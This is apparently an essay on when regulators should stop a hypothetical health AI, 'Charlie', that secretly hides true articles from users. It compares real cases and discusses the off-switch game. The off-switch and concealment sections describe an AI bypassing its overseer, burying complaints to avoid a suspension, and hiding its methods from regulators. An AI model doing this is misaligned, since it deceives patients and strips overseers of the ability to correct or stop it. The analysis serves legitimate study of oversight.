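In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began a programme called Keystone to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters placed in large veins. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, led it with the state's hospital association. Staff had to wash their hands, use sterile gowns and drapes, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin, and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed. They used a checklist to make sure nobody skipped a step.

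Foubister reports for the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, that 103 units used the checklist and infections fell by up to 66 per cent. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to zero.

Nobody asked the patients or the staff whether they agreed to be part of a study. Pronovost had sent his plan to the Johns Hopkins review board, which exempted it from full review. After the results appeared in a medical journal, someone complained to the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal agency that enforces the rules on research with human subjects. In July 2007 the agency found that the exemption was a mistake (Office for Human Research Protections, 2007). The board had used a category meant for research on existing records, but the hospitals had not yet collected these records when the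 application arrived. The plan also included testing how the safety measures affected patients, and the board's reviewer had ticked the box for research. The agency concluded that Johns Hopkins had carried out research on patients and staff without proper review or consent.

### Did the agency stop the checklist?

The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande wrote in the *New York Times* in December 2007 that the agency had shut the programme down, and called the decision "bizarre and dangerous". Foubister also writes that the agency shut it down. The agency denied this, saying in a statement quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* that it had not prohibited any hospital from using a checklist.

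The letters from the Office for Human Research Protections mostly support its version. In July the office asked Johns Hopkins for a plan to correct the faults, but did not order anyone to stop. By November the hospital association had told the hospitals to suspend "all activities related to the Initiative" until a review board approved them, as the office acknowledged in a letter to the association. According to the office, Johns Hopkins had given Pronovost a similar instruction, and he had confirmed to the university that work with the project's data had stopped. So the university and the association suspended the project themselves, but they did so because the office had found them in breach of federal rules.

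The hospitals seem to have taken "all activities" to mean the research, though the phrase could have included the checklist. The association's president said the hospitals had stopped collecting and reporting data, but that the ruling did not require them to give up safety practices that were now normal care. The project's director said only that "it may be the case" that hospitals were still using those practices. When the Office for Human Research Protections (2008) closed the case, it described the suspended activities as data collection and surveys, and accepted that the infection-control measures had become standard practice in Michigan.

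Most likely, the research stopped but hospitals kept using the checklist. It is hard to be certain that every unit did, because the hospitals were no longer sending in the data that might have shown a lapse.

Koski (2008), in *Tipping Point, Over the Top, or Just Noncompliance as Usual?*, also concludes that Gawande got the facts wrong. Koski is a former director of the agency, so he may be inclined to defend it, but he reports that even Pronovost agreed the study was designed as research. Gawande's alarm had some basis, however, because the agency's original finding covered the safety programme itself as well as the measurement of its results. Michigan's hospitals could keep using the checklist because it was already routine there, but a hospital about to adopt it as part of the study would have had to wait. Gawande wrote that Johns Hopkins had halted plans to extend the programme to two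 other states.

Pronovost's team applied again and asked for a quick review instead of an exemption. "We checked a different box, and it was quickly approved," Pronovost says in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*. The approval came on 4 January 2008, according to the Office for Human Research Protections. In February the agency announced, in *OHRP Concludes Case Regarding Johns Hopkins University Research on Hospital Infections* (2008), that Michigan's hospitals could continue with the checklist and no longer needed a review board's approval. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent, which no one had requested.

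### Two views of what went wrong

That month the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two commentaries, which Respectful Insolence's *When human subjects protection stifles innovation, part II* (2008) quotes at length. Neither held that the researchers had wronged the patients, but they blamed the dispute on different things.

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Ezekiel Emanuel accepted that the project was research but argued that it did not need each patient's consent. They reasoned that consent is meant to protect people from research risks they have not accepted and to respect their autonomy. Every step on the checklist was already standard care, so the study exposed patients to no extra risk. The hospitals could have introduced the checklist without any research, and the patients' general consent to treatment would have covered it. Only the counting of infections was purely research,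 and it could not hurt anyone. They concluded that no patient could reasonably object. They also pointed out that asking each patient was impractical, because an intensive care unit has to adopt such a routine for everyone.

Mary Ann Baily of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, blamed the regulations. She argued that if an experienced review board and the agency could disagree about what the rules required, ordinary hospitals had little hope of interpreting them correctly. Hospitals afraid of penalties might avoid useful projects, and the rules would then harm the patients they were meant to protect.

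Miller and Emanuel's argument would not excuse Charlie, because Charlie's experiments add a risk and its filter is not standard care. Charlie could also ask each user for consent, which an intensive care unit could not do with its patients.

Baily's worry is more relevant, because the agency's position could reward hospitals for not studying whether the checklist worked. A hospital that adopted it without studying the results would not need a research review. The agency replied that hospitals may track their own results without coming under the rules. In *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008), a letter to Pronovost about his plans for other states, the agency wrote that a programme counts as part of the research if a hospital adopts it for a research purpose, or if someone has "altered or controlled" it to answer a research question.

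By this test, Charlie's experiments are research, because the software varies people's treatment to learn from the results. The dose calculator is not research, and neither is the filter, because the Benevolence Team hid articles to change what users did, not to learn anything. A regulator using only this test would flag the experiments but not the filter, which is arguably worse.

Pronovost told Foubister that the dispute had also stalled many improvement projects outside Michigan, while hospitals tried to work out whether they needed a review. Nobody has counted the resulting deaths, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit. If the checklist could have cut deaths from these infections by 66 per cent in every American hospital, a month's delay in all of them would have led to about 1,500 avoidable deaths. Only a small share of hospitals can have been waiting for an answer, and if it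 was 1 in 100, the delay led to about 15 avoidable deaths a month.

### Did the checklist save lives?

The hospital association estimated that the participating units had 1,578 fewer deaths than expected over 15 months, according to Drug Topics' *Keystone ICU project drives down mortality rates*. That figure depends on how many deaths the association expected, and there was no comparison group.

HealthExec, a trade publication, reports that a later study by Allison Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues compared older patients in Michigan's intensive care units with similar patients at 364 hospitals in 11 other Midwestern states. By the second year after the Keystone programme began, the odds of dying in hospital had fallen by 24 per cent in Michigan and 16 per cent in the other states. So about two-thirds of Michigan's improvement also happened in places without the programme. The remaining third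 is still a large benefit, but the study could not show how much of it came from the checklist, because Keystone also included measures to prevent pneumonia and improve teamwork. Length of stay did not differ clearly between the groups.

When English hospitals copied the programme between 2009 and 2011, their infection rates also fell sharply. But the rates were already falling before staff were trained, and the training did not speed up the decline. Part of the benefit in Michigan may likewise have come from a general improvement in hospital hygiene.

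None of these comparisons existed when the agency acted in 2007. It knew that infections had fallen a great deal, but nobody could have said how many people would die if hospitals stopped using the checklist.

### Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that learns to predict the next event in a person's medical history, such as a diagnosis or a hospital stay, much as a chatbot's language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Researchers at two London universities trained it on the records of about 57 million people in England, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The records included hospital admissions and COVID-19 vaccinations, according to Barrie (2025) in *AI to forecast health interventions based on nationwide NHS data*. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, had removed identifying information and kept the records inside its own secure system.

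The researchers hoped the model would find groups at high risk early enough to save lives, and help the health service plan and reduce inequalities. UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* mentions earlier work in which Foresight predicted patients' health using data from two hospital trusts. But the national version was a pilot, and its benefit had not yet been shown.

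The objection came from family doctors (GPs), whose surgeries had supplied patients' records for research on COVID-19. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the doctors' union and the professional body for GPs both said they had not known that NHS England was using those records to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee was "very surprised and extremely concerned", Patient Safety Learning reports, and questioned whether this use was lawful. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

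The original purpose would exclude very little if it were read loosely enough to cover Foresight. NHS England could argue that the model fits, since it describes Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, but almost any illness that someone has had since 2020 is an outcome "following" the pandemic. The doctors' complaint doesn't depend on a leak, because patients tell their GP things in confidence, and a GP who doesn't know where the records go cannot tell them what they are agreeing to.

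NHS England paused Foresight in June 2025, and its website still described the project as "currently paused" more than a year later, in July 2026. The Michigan researchers, by contrast, had a review board's approval within months.

The government has meanwhile allowed NHS England to share the same GP data with approved research studies, for patients who have given explicit consent (NHS England, 2026). Gray (2026) presented the new directions to NHS England's board in March, in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. They would not be enough to restart Foresight, because most of the 57 million people have never joined such a study. The privacy campaign group medConfidential objects even to this use. Its *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* argues that GPs supplied the data for use in the pandemic only and had no choice about the change.

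Pausing Foresight took no treatment away from anyone. If the model would eventually have saved lives, the pause may have delayed that, but nobody can identify who would have benefited or estimate how many. The same is true of Charlie's use of old hospital records to improve its dose calculator, except that Charlie's users already rely on the result.

### Streams

Streams was a phone app that alerted hospital staff when a patient's blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built it with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. The app detected the injury using a standard formula that the health service already used, not machine learning.

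The Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test the app before doctors began relying on it. Most of these patients had no kidney injury, and the hospitals had not adequately told them how their records would be used. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. It found that patients would not have reasonably expected this use, and it was not satisfied that the test needed so many records.

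The Commissioner required the Royal Free to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an independent audit, but did not order the hospitals to switch off the Streams app. Doctors went on using it, and in 2018 the auditors reported that the Royal Free's use of the app at that time was lawful.

In a 2019 evaluation of Streams, Connell and colleagues compared patients before and after the app's introduction, and also looked at a hospital that didn't have it. Staff with the app recognised kidney injury sooner. But patients' kidney recovery and survival did not suddenly improve when the app arrived, and the longer-term trend in recovery was not clearly better than at the other hospital. The study also covered a specialist response team and a new treatment protocol, so it could not isolate the app's effect. In 2021, four years after the ruling,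 Google announced that it would withdraw the app.

The Commissioner could leave Streams running because the fault was in how the hospitals had tested it. A patient's alert worked the same way whether or not DeepMind had received other patients' records two years earlier. The Charlie company could make a similar argument for keeping its dose calculator, but not its filter.

### Koko

Koko is an online service where people in distress write about their problems and other users reply with encouragement. In late 2022 it let the people replying ask OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to draft a message, which they could send, edit or discard.

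Koko's co-founder, Robert Morris, described the results on Twitter in January 2023. The service had used the feature to support about 4,000 people. Replies took half as long with the model's help, and recipients rated them significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, but the ratings did not measure whether recipients later felt better.

Accounts differ on what the recipients knew. Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy felt empty. Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris answered that the people replying had chosen to use the feature, and that recipients saw a notice that a bot had helped. Critics objected that a notice is not consent to an experiment, and that no ethics board had reviewed the project.

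These accounts are hard to reconcile. If recipients saw the notice, they rated the messages highly despite knowing about the bot, and disclosure did less damage than Morris's first account suggests. If they missed the notice or did not understand it, the high ratings may have depended on their ignorance. The Koko case therefore doesn't show whether disclosure would destroy the benefit of a method like Charlie's.

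No regulator intervened. Koko withdrew the feature because Morris and his colleagues thought it made the exchanges less genuine. The public criticism came later, after Morris wrote about the feature, which by then was already gone. Koko's users lost replies that were faster and apparently better liked, but they could still write to one another without the model.

### How the cases compare

| | Keystone | Foresight | Streams | Koko |
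|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Fewer infections, and probably fewer deaths | None yet | Faster recognition of kidney injury, with no clear gain in recovery | Higher ratings and faster replies |
| What people were not asked or told | Patients and staff did not consent to the study | GPs did not know that the model used their patients' records | Patients did not know that DeepMind had their records | Disputed, but nobody sought formal consent |
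| Who intervened | A federal agency, after a complaint | Doctors' organisations | The Information Commissioner | Koko itself |
| What stopped | Data collection and surveys | The whole project | Nothing | The AI drafts |
| What followed | Approval within months | Still paused in July 2026 | New safeguards, and withdrawal in 2021 | Public criticism |

No regulator took a working treatment away from patients in any of the four cases. Keystone and Koko each lost one function, and Streams lost none. Foresight stopped completely, but it had no patients yet. These cases somewhat support removing Charlie's hidden methods while leaving the dose calculator running.

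The cases are less useful for deciding what to do about a hidden method that itself saves lives. Michigan's checklist prevented infections because staff washed their hands and used sterile drapes, so it would have worked just as well if the researchers had put up a notice about the study in every unit. Charlie's filter might not work as well if people knew about it. None of the regulators had to choose between honesty and saving lives. The closest case was Koko, which had to give up only higher ratings and shorter waits.

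When regulators acted on Keystone and Streams, no one had proven how many lives the programmes saved. Controlled studies came years later, and both programmes showed smaller benefits than their supporters had hoped for. A regulator who had accepted the early claims in full would have overestimated what patients stood to lose.

The four cases are also a biased sample. Keystone and Koko drew complaints because the people who ran them described their work in public, as Charlie's developers did. A company that hid its methods and published nothing could avoid such challenges for years, and its users might never learn whether the methods had helped them.

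## Who should decide to stop the system, and by what test?

Suppose a former employee tells a health regulator about National Charlie's filter, and the company replies that switching it off will lead to 200 more deaths a year. No regulator in the four real cases had to answer a claim like that. The regulator in this case has to decide what the company must prove and what should happen to the filter in the meantime.

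### Is stopping a system worse than never starting it?

Hardly anyone would have blamed the regulator for 200 deaths a year if she had refused to allow the filter before its launch, but many people will if she bans it now, although the same number die either way. A utilitarian sees no difference between the two decisions. People who do see one usually think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, as pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull him out.

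It can be hard to say whether withdrawing help is killing or letting die. A doctor who turns off a ventilator at her patient's request lets him die, but a greedy nephew who sneaks into the ward and flips the same switch kills him. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), explains the difference partly by who provided the help and whether it needs more effort from them to keep working. By this test, if the company switched off its own filter, it would be letting people die, since its software has to keep sorting articles every day. The regulator looks more like the nephew, because the filter isn't hers. But she would be stopping the company from doing something to people without their permission. If a court stops a surgeon from transplanting kidneys that he took without asking, patients on his waiting list may die, but few people would say that the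 court had killed them.

Dependence makes a clearer difference. Someone who has used Charlie for years may have forgotten how to calculate a dose, or given up her regular appointments with a nurse. Suppose half of the 5 million users are out of practice, and 1 in 10,000 of them makes a fatal mistake soon after the app closes. Closing it would then lead to 250 deaths that would not have happened if Charlie had never existed. A regulator who closes the app therefore owes its users a transition that she would not have owed them if she had refused to license it. This argument applies much more strongly to the dose calculator than to the filter, because users can't have changed their habits in response to a filter they don't know about.

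The regulator may also prefer the present arrangement only because it is already in place. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). When someone thinks a change in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. Anyone who answers yes has to explain why the current position is best. Suppose the open version has run for five years, and the company asks permission to start secretly hiding true reports from 500,000 people to prevent 200 more deaths a year. A regulator who would refuse that request needs a reason to let the filter continue. The harm caused by a transition can be such a reason, but switching off the filter would do little harm apart from the deaths themselves, which count equally in both cases.

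### Five conditions for overriding other values

*Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) proposed five conditions that a health measure should meet before it overrides values such as liberty or privacy: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. It added the last three because the first two alone would amount to a utilitarian test. *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* (ten Have, de Beaufort and colleagues, 2010) compared the list with five other frameworks, two of which offered no criteria for settling conflicts between values.

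Effectiveness means that the measure will probably protect public health. The regulator has to assess this separately for each function. For the filter, the company has only a correlation between reading and testing, plus a model that estimates lives saved from the number of tests. *Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice* (Marckmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) would have her settle effectiveness first, since a measure with no expected benefit over the alternatives needs no further discussion. The paper allows a programme to go ahead on weaker evidence if those in charge openly explain why, but the company can't do that while the filter is secret.

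A measure is proportionate if its probable benefits outweigh everything it infringes. Childress and colleagues don't believe any formula can settle this. On one set of assumptions used earlier, the hidden methods produced a net gain of 500 QALYs a year, but a net loss of 500 if they worked half as well as the company believed. Those figures counted the harm to users but gave no further weight to rights. Reasonable regulators could disagree about whether the filter is proportionate. The experiments do worse on a rule from the bioethicist Nancy Kass, reported by ten Have and colleagues, that a programme must do more good the more unevenly it spreads its burdens and benefits.

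Necessity rules out a troubling measure if a less troubling one would achieve the same goal. In an example from Childress and colleagues, paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment takes priority over locking them up, other things being equal. The company will say that nothing else prevents the last 200 deaths. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, point out that the necessity condition can only be used to compare measures that work equally well. It therefore can't settle the choice between the full system, which prevents 1,000 deaths, and the open version, which prevents 800, so that choice depends again on proportionality.

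The regulator can still use the condition if she changes the comparison. If the company spent the filter's budget on nurses who phone high-risk users, the open version might prevent 1,000 deaths, and the filter would be unnecessary. If the nurses prevented only 150 extra deaths, the condition would again be inconclusive. Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who favour the more intrusive measure, though they don't always require those people to try the alternatives first.

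Least infringement requires the company to intrude no more than it must to reach its goal. Allen and Selgelid argue that this repeats the previous condition, because a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would do as well. Childress and colleagues suggest that one condition might concern the kind of measure and the other its degree. Allen and Selgelid reply that the two can't always be separated, since a tax of a million per cent on sugary drinks is effectively a ban. On either reading, the regulator can ask what the company could cut without losing any lives. For instance, the company could run its experiments on volunteers and leave forum posts out of any profile that works as well without them.

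Public justification requires the company to explain the infringement to the people affected "whenever possible". A filter that works only while users don't know about it can't meet this condition. Childress and colleagues accept that officials may, in rare cases, withhold information temporarily, for example if publicity about a cluster of suicides could lead to more. But the company wants to hide the filter indefinitely. Being a business doesn't exempt it either. Childress and colleagues think private groups often have more freedom than governments because they don't answer to voters, but still expect these groups to respect autonomy and disclose conflicts of interest. National Charlie's operator has such a conflict because it profits from good results.

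The dose calculator and the reminders can meet all five conditions. A filter that users chose could too, if a trial showed that it worked. The secret filter fails the last condition however many lives it saves. A regulator who thinks the conditions are too strict still has a problem, because she doesn't know how many lives the secret filter saves.

### What would a pause cost?

The regulator could suspend the system while experts investigate. Suspending all of it for two months would lead to about 167 deaths that it would have prevented, while suspending only the hidden methods would lead to about 33. The other 134 or so people would die because the regulator had no way to switch off the hidden methods alone. Developers can avoid this by building systems whose functions work separately, and regulators can require this before launch.

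Whether a review is worth 33 lives depends on what it might find. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the hidden methods add 2,000 QALYs a year, as the company claims, and a 30 per cent chance that they lose 10,000, perhaps because the filter hides a warning and the average filtered user loses about a week of healthy life as a result. If she lets the company carry on, the expected result for the year is 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 10,000, a loss of 1,600 QALYs, even though the methods are probably beneficial.

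If she removes them for good, she neither gains nor loses compared with the open version. If she pauses them for two months and the review then reaches the correct verdict, they return only if they are beneficial, in which case they run for ten months of the year. The expected gain is 0.7 × 2,000 × 10/12, or about 1,170 QALYs.

A real review can reject a good method or approve a bad one. The table assumes that it is equally likely to judge good and bad methods correctly.

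| Decision about the hidden methods | Expected QALYs in the first year |
|---|---|
| Carry on without a review | −1,600 |
| Remove them for good | 0 |
| Pause for two months, then a correct verdict | +1,170 |
| Pause, then a verdict that is right 90% of the time | +800 |
| Pause, then a verdict that is right 80% of the time | +430 |
| Pause, then a verdict that is right 60% of the time | −300 |

If reviewers judged fewer than about 68 per cent of the methods correctly, the regulator would do better to remove them all without a review. The kind of mistake matters too. Compared with removing every method, a review that approved no harmful methods but rejected half of the good ones would gain about 580 QALYs, while one that approved every good method and half of the harmful ones would lose about 80. Reviewers who rely on the company's own account are likely to approve harmful methods.

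Two months is also too short to measure the filter's effect on deaths, since a trial would take about four years. In two months, reviewers could read what the filter had hidden, check whether any of it was an important warning, and find out how often the software misclassified people. With that evidence, they might judge correctly nine times in ten whether there was a serious error, but it would hardly help them tell whether the filter had prevented 200 deaths or 150.

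The company might ask to keep the methods running during the review. On these figures, that would gain 900 QALYs with a correct verdict, which is less than pausing would gain, because the methods are expected to do more harm than good until someone has checked them. If the regulator were more than about 83 per cent confident that the methods were beneficial, she should leave them on while she investigated. Above about 97 per cent, even a two-month pause with a correct verdict would be worse than no review. These thresholds assume that the pause ends on time, and Foresight's had already lasted more than a year. A pause that lasted all year would gain nothing in that year, so the regulator should set an end date and say what happens if the reviewers miss it.

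### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have used a similar calculation to ask when an AI system has reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which may be negative.

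If the human always knows whether U is positive, the robot never does worse by waiting, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. With the figures above, waiting is worth 0.7 × 2,000, or 1,400 QALYs, compared with −1,600 for acting and 0 for switching off. The two-month pause was worth only about 1,170 QALYs because the delay lost a sixth of the benefit.

The robot has less to gain from waiting as it grows more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the methods are good, acting is worth 1,880 QALYs and waiting 1,980. But if the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth only about 1,770, so a robot acting in her interest has reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the sensible example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

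For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve, they show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² measures its uncertainty. π′(U) is how much more likely the human is to approve when the action becomes slightly better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting only if her decisions depend on how good the action is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that a robot has less reason to defer to people if it is too certain of what they want and sure that they are irrational.

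The robot may be wrong about its own reliability. Suppose Charlie, or the company, is 99 per cent sure its methods are good, when the chance is only 70 per cent. It then expects to gain by ignoring a regulator who is right nine times in ten. In fact, ignoring her would lose 1,600 QALYs on average, while waiting for her decision would gain 960.

An automated Charlie whose only goal was better blood sugar would have no uncertainty of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that such a system has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. Charlie could do this just by ranking complaints about the app so low that few people see them and nobody calls for a suspension. But designers can't simply make a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

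The game leaves out a lot. It involves one decision, the robot loses nothing by asking, and the robot has no interests apart from the human's. In practice, a regulator's approval takes time, and a company that sells Charlie also wants to make money.

### Hiding methods from the people in charge

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that even a helpful system with a perfectly rational overseer may then do better by sometimes acting without asking.

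In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old operating system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Each combination is equally likely. Running code that matches the system gains 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new. New code crashes the old system and loses 5 points, but old code on the new system loses only 1. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old, which gains 1 point on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average gain is 1.75.

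The solution is for the assistant to tell the overseer everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can do this, she can make the decision alone without any loss. Telling her only a little more is less dependable, because in some cases the assistant then defers to her less under the best policy. This gives the regulator a reason to demand the filter's full records instead of the company's summary.

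Moral reasons support the same conclusion. Hiding the filter from patients wrongs them, but a regulator who knows about it can still look for suppressed warnings and stop the filter. If the company also hides it from the regulator, every patient loses that protection.

Hiding the filter also undermines the company's defence. The company justifies the filter by the lives it saves, but nobody can check that claim without knowing that the filter exists. Even a truthful figure of 200 would be weak evidence if it came from people who had hidden what they were measuring. Suppose companies conceal 40 per cent of harmful methods from regulators but only 10 per cent of beneficial ones. A regulator who was 70 per cent confident that a company's methods were beneficial, and then learned that the company had concealed them, should lower her confidence to about 37 per cent. The expected result of letting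 the methods continue would fall from −1,600 QALYs to about −5,600.

A regulator can examine the filter in confidence, so a company can't object that inspection would ruin it. This would partly solve the earlier problem that a company can't publish evidence for a secret method without revealing the method. The regulator can learn whether the filter works, but users still haven't agreed to its use.

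### What AI developers say about their own systems

Some AI companies publish rules for their models, covering both manipulation and oversight. *Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Fortune (2026) noted in January 2026 that Anthropic expected its thinking to change.

Anthropic generally wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of ethics when the two conflict, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. Anthropic also says this doesn't mean blind obedience. Under these rules, a model that believed Charlie's filter saved 200 lives could argue against a suspension but could not try to evade it.

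Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions, including by selective emphasis, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. A Claude model would break this rule if it answered a patient's question as if specialists agreed when it knew they didn't. But the rule covers only what Claude itself asserts. A program like Charlie, which ranks other people's articles, arguably asserts nothing, so Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm would have to cover it. Anthropic also defines deception as creating false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood. The company behind Charlie could therefore repeat the argument from hypothetical agreement and say that most users would consent.

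OpenAI takes a similar position on manipulation. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaves, and to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". When OpenAI announced an edition of these rules, it wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one that its models should pursue independently. That would rule out a Charlie that decided for itself to hide articles for the good of public health.

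These documents state what the companies intend. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not match its constitution, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A diabetes app built on another company's model, or on its developer's own, might have no such rules. The regulator can use the documents as a standard that leading developers accept, but she can't assume anyone has met it.

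### Ways of asking people

If the company wants to keep a method, it can often ask the people affected. The right way to ask depends on the method.

Under an opt-out system, the company may use people's data unless they object. England has tried this for health records. *Nudging Consent & the New Opt-Out System* (Meszaros, Ho and Corrales Compagnucci, 2020) describes how the government launched a programme called care.data in 2013 to collect patients' records in a national database without their consent. The government had not properly consulted the public, and the health service paused the programme several times before cancelling it in 2016. Two years later the government introduced a national opt-out.

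Letting users opt out would help with Charlie's problem of biased data. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of users refused to share their readings, so the developers saw a monthly rate of dangerous blood sugar drops of 2 per cent instead of the true 2.8. If only 3 per cent opted out, and they had the same high rate as those who refused, the developers would see 2.7 per cent.

The weakness of an opt-out is that people may stay silent only because they haven't noticed the choice. Meszaros and colleagues cite organ donation figures of 99 per cent in countries with an opt-out and 4.35 per cent in Denmark, which asks people to opt in. These figures count people registered as willing, not actual donations, and the gap is much more likely to come from the form than from Danes being more selfish. An opt-out can also offer less protection than it seems to. In the older English system, only one choice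 stopped records from being shared beyond a patient's own care, and the government planned to remove it.

An opt-out may be enough for using blood sugar readings to improve the dose calculator, if the notice is clear and refusing is easy. Broad consent could also cover this, since someone who agrees to research on diabetes care can foresee that researchers will study her readings. Neither would be enough for the filter, because a user who agreed to "improvements in diabetes care" would not expect the app to hide true reports from her.

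Consent also can't make up for poor evidence. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) distinguishes uses of AI that depend on a patient's preferences, such as talking to a mental health chatbot, from those built into the way a hospital works, such as automatic warnings of sepsis. Patients should decide for themselves whether to use the first kind. But in both cases someone has to establish that the tool is safe and effective before it is used with any patient. If Charlie's dose calculator were unreliable, a signature would not make it acceptable. The paper also criticises forms that patients must accept in full or go without care, which is how Charlie's fine print worked.

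Marckmann and colleagues think a democratically legitimate public decision should replace individual consent where such consent is impossible, as with water fluoridation. Such a decision could cover old hospital records of patients who can't be traced. It should not replace individual consent to the filter, because Charlie can switch the filter on or off for each user. Marckmann and colleagues add that losing a possible health benefit is not in itself an argument for a more restrictive measure.

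A public decision should also be open to revision. Childress and colleagues describe how critics defeated early calls for compulsory HIV tests for pregnant women. When a drug was shown to prevent mothers from infecting their babies, the case for some kind of screening became much stronger, and people began to argue about whether it should be voluntary. If a trial showed that Charlie's filter prevented far more deaths than expected, the public might also want to reconsider its decision.

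The software should not make these decisions itself. In *Key considerations in the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public health*, Bavli and Galea (2024) imagine asking an AI to set speed limits. A limit of 25 miles an hour everywhere would save lives, but people also want to get where they are going, and it is unclear how the system would weigh that. Bavli and Galea argue that such conflicts call for talking with the communities concerned, which current AI can't do the way health workers can.

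### Independent boards and research without consent

A regulator can't watch an app's experiments every day. Large medical trials often have a monitoring board of independent experts, who see the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. Part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial ended this way in 1989. Doctors had prescribed two drugs after heart attacks because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. The regulator should fear a similar result from a system rewarded for blood sugar, which could improve that measure while harming patients.

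A board for Charlie would need access to all of Charlie's records and the power to suspend a single function. It should also fix its stopping rules in advance, because frequent checking produces false alarms. If a board checked the data ten times as they accumulated and stopped whenever a difference passed the usual 5 per cent test, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of stopping an experiment in which the two plans were equally good. Boards therefore demand stronger evidence at early checks.

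American rules let a review board waive consent for research that poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination. The research must also be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must inform participants afterwards. The agency in the Keystone case thought the checklist study would probably have qualified for a waiver.

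Charlie's use of old, anonymised hospital records might qualify too, because finding thousands of former patients would be very hard. The experiments would be much less likely to qualify, because Charlie could easily ask users for permission. A month on a worse treatment plan might also count as minimal risk for a healthy user, but hardly for a frail one. The filter isn't research, so a board with authority only over research could stop the experiments without ever reviewing the filter.

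### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. It applies even if the system was not intended to have this effect, but only if the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone "significant harm".

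Charlie's filter could meet every part of this definition except the last, significant harm. It deceives users about the state of research, and the company wants them to decide differently as a result. If the filter only makes users healthier, the ban probably doesn't apply. Significant harm can also be psychological or financial, but the Act doesn't treat the loss of an informed choice as enough by itself.

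This gives the company only limited reassurance. The legal test is whether a person or group is likely to suffer significant harm, and the text doesn't provide for subtracting that harm from other people's gains. If the filter prevented 200 deaths but was likely to blind 20 users by hiding a warning, the company could not defend the filter simply by citing its overall benefit. The introduction to the Act also allows for lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, but it gives explicit consent as an example of what those standards involve, and the filter doesn't have that consent.

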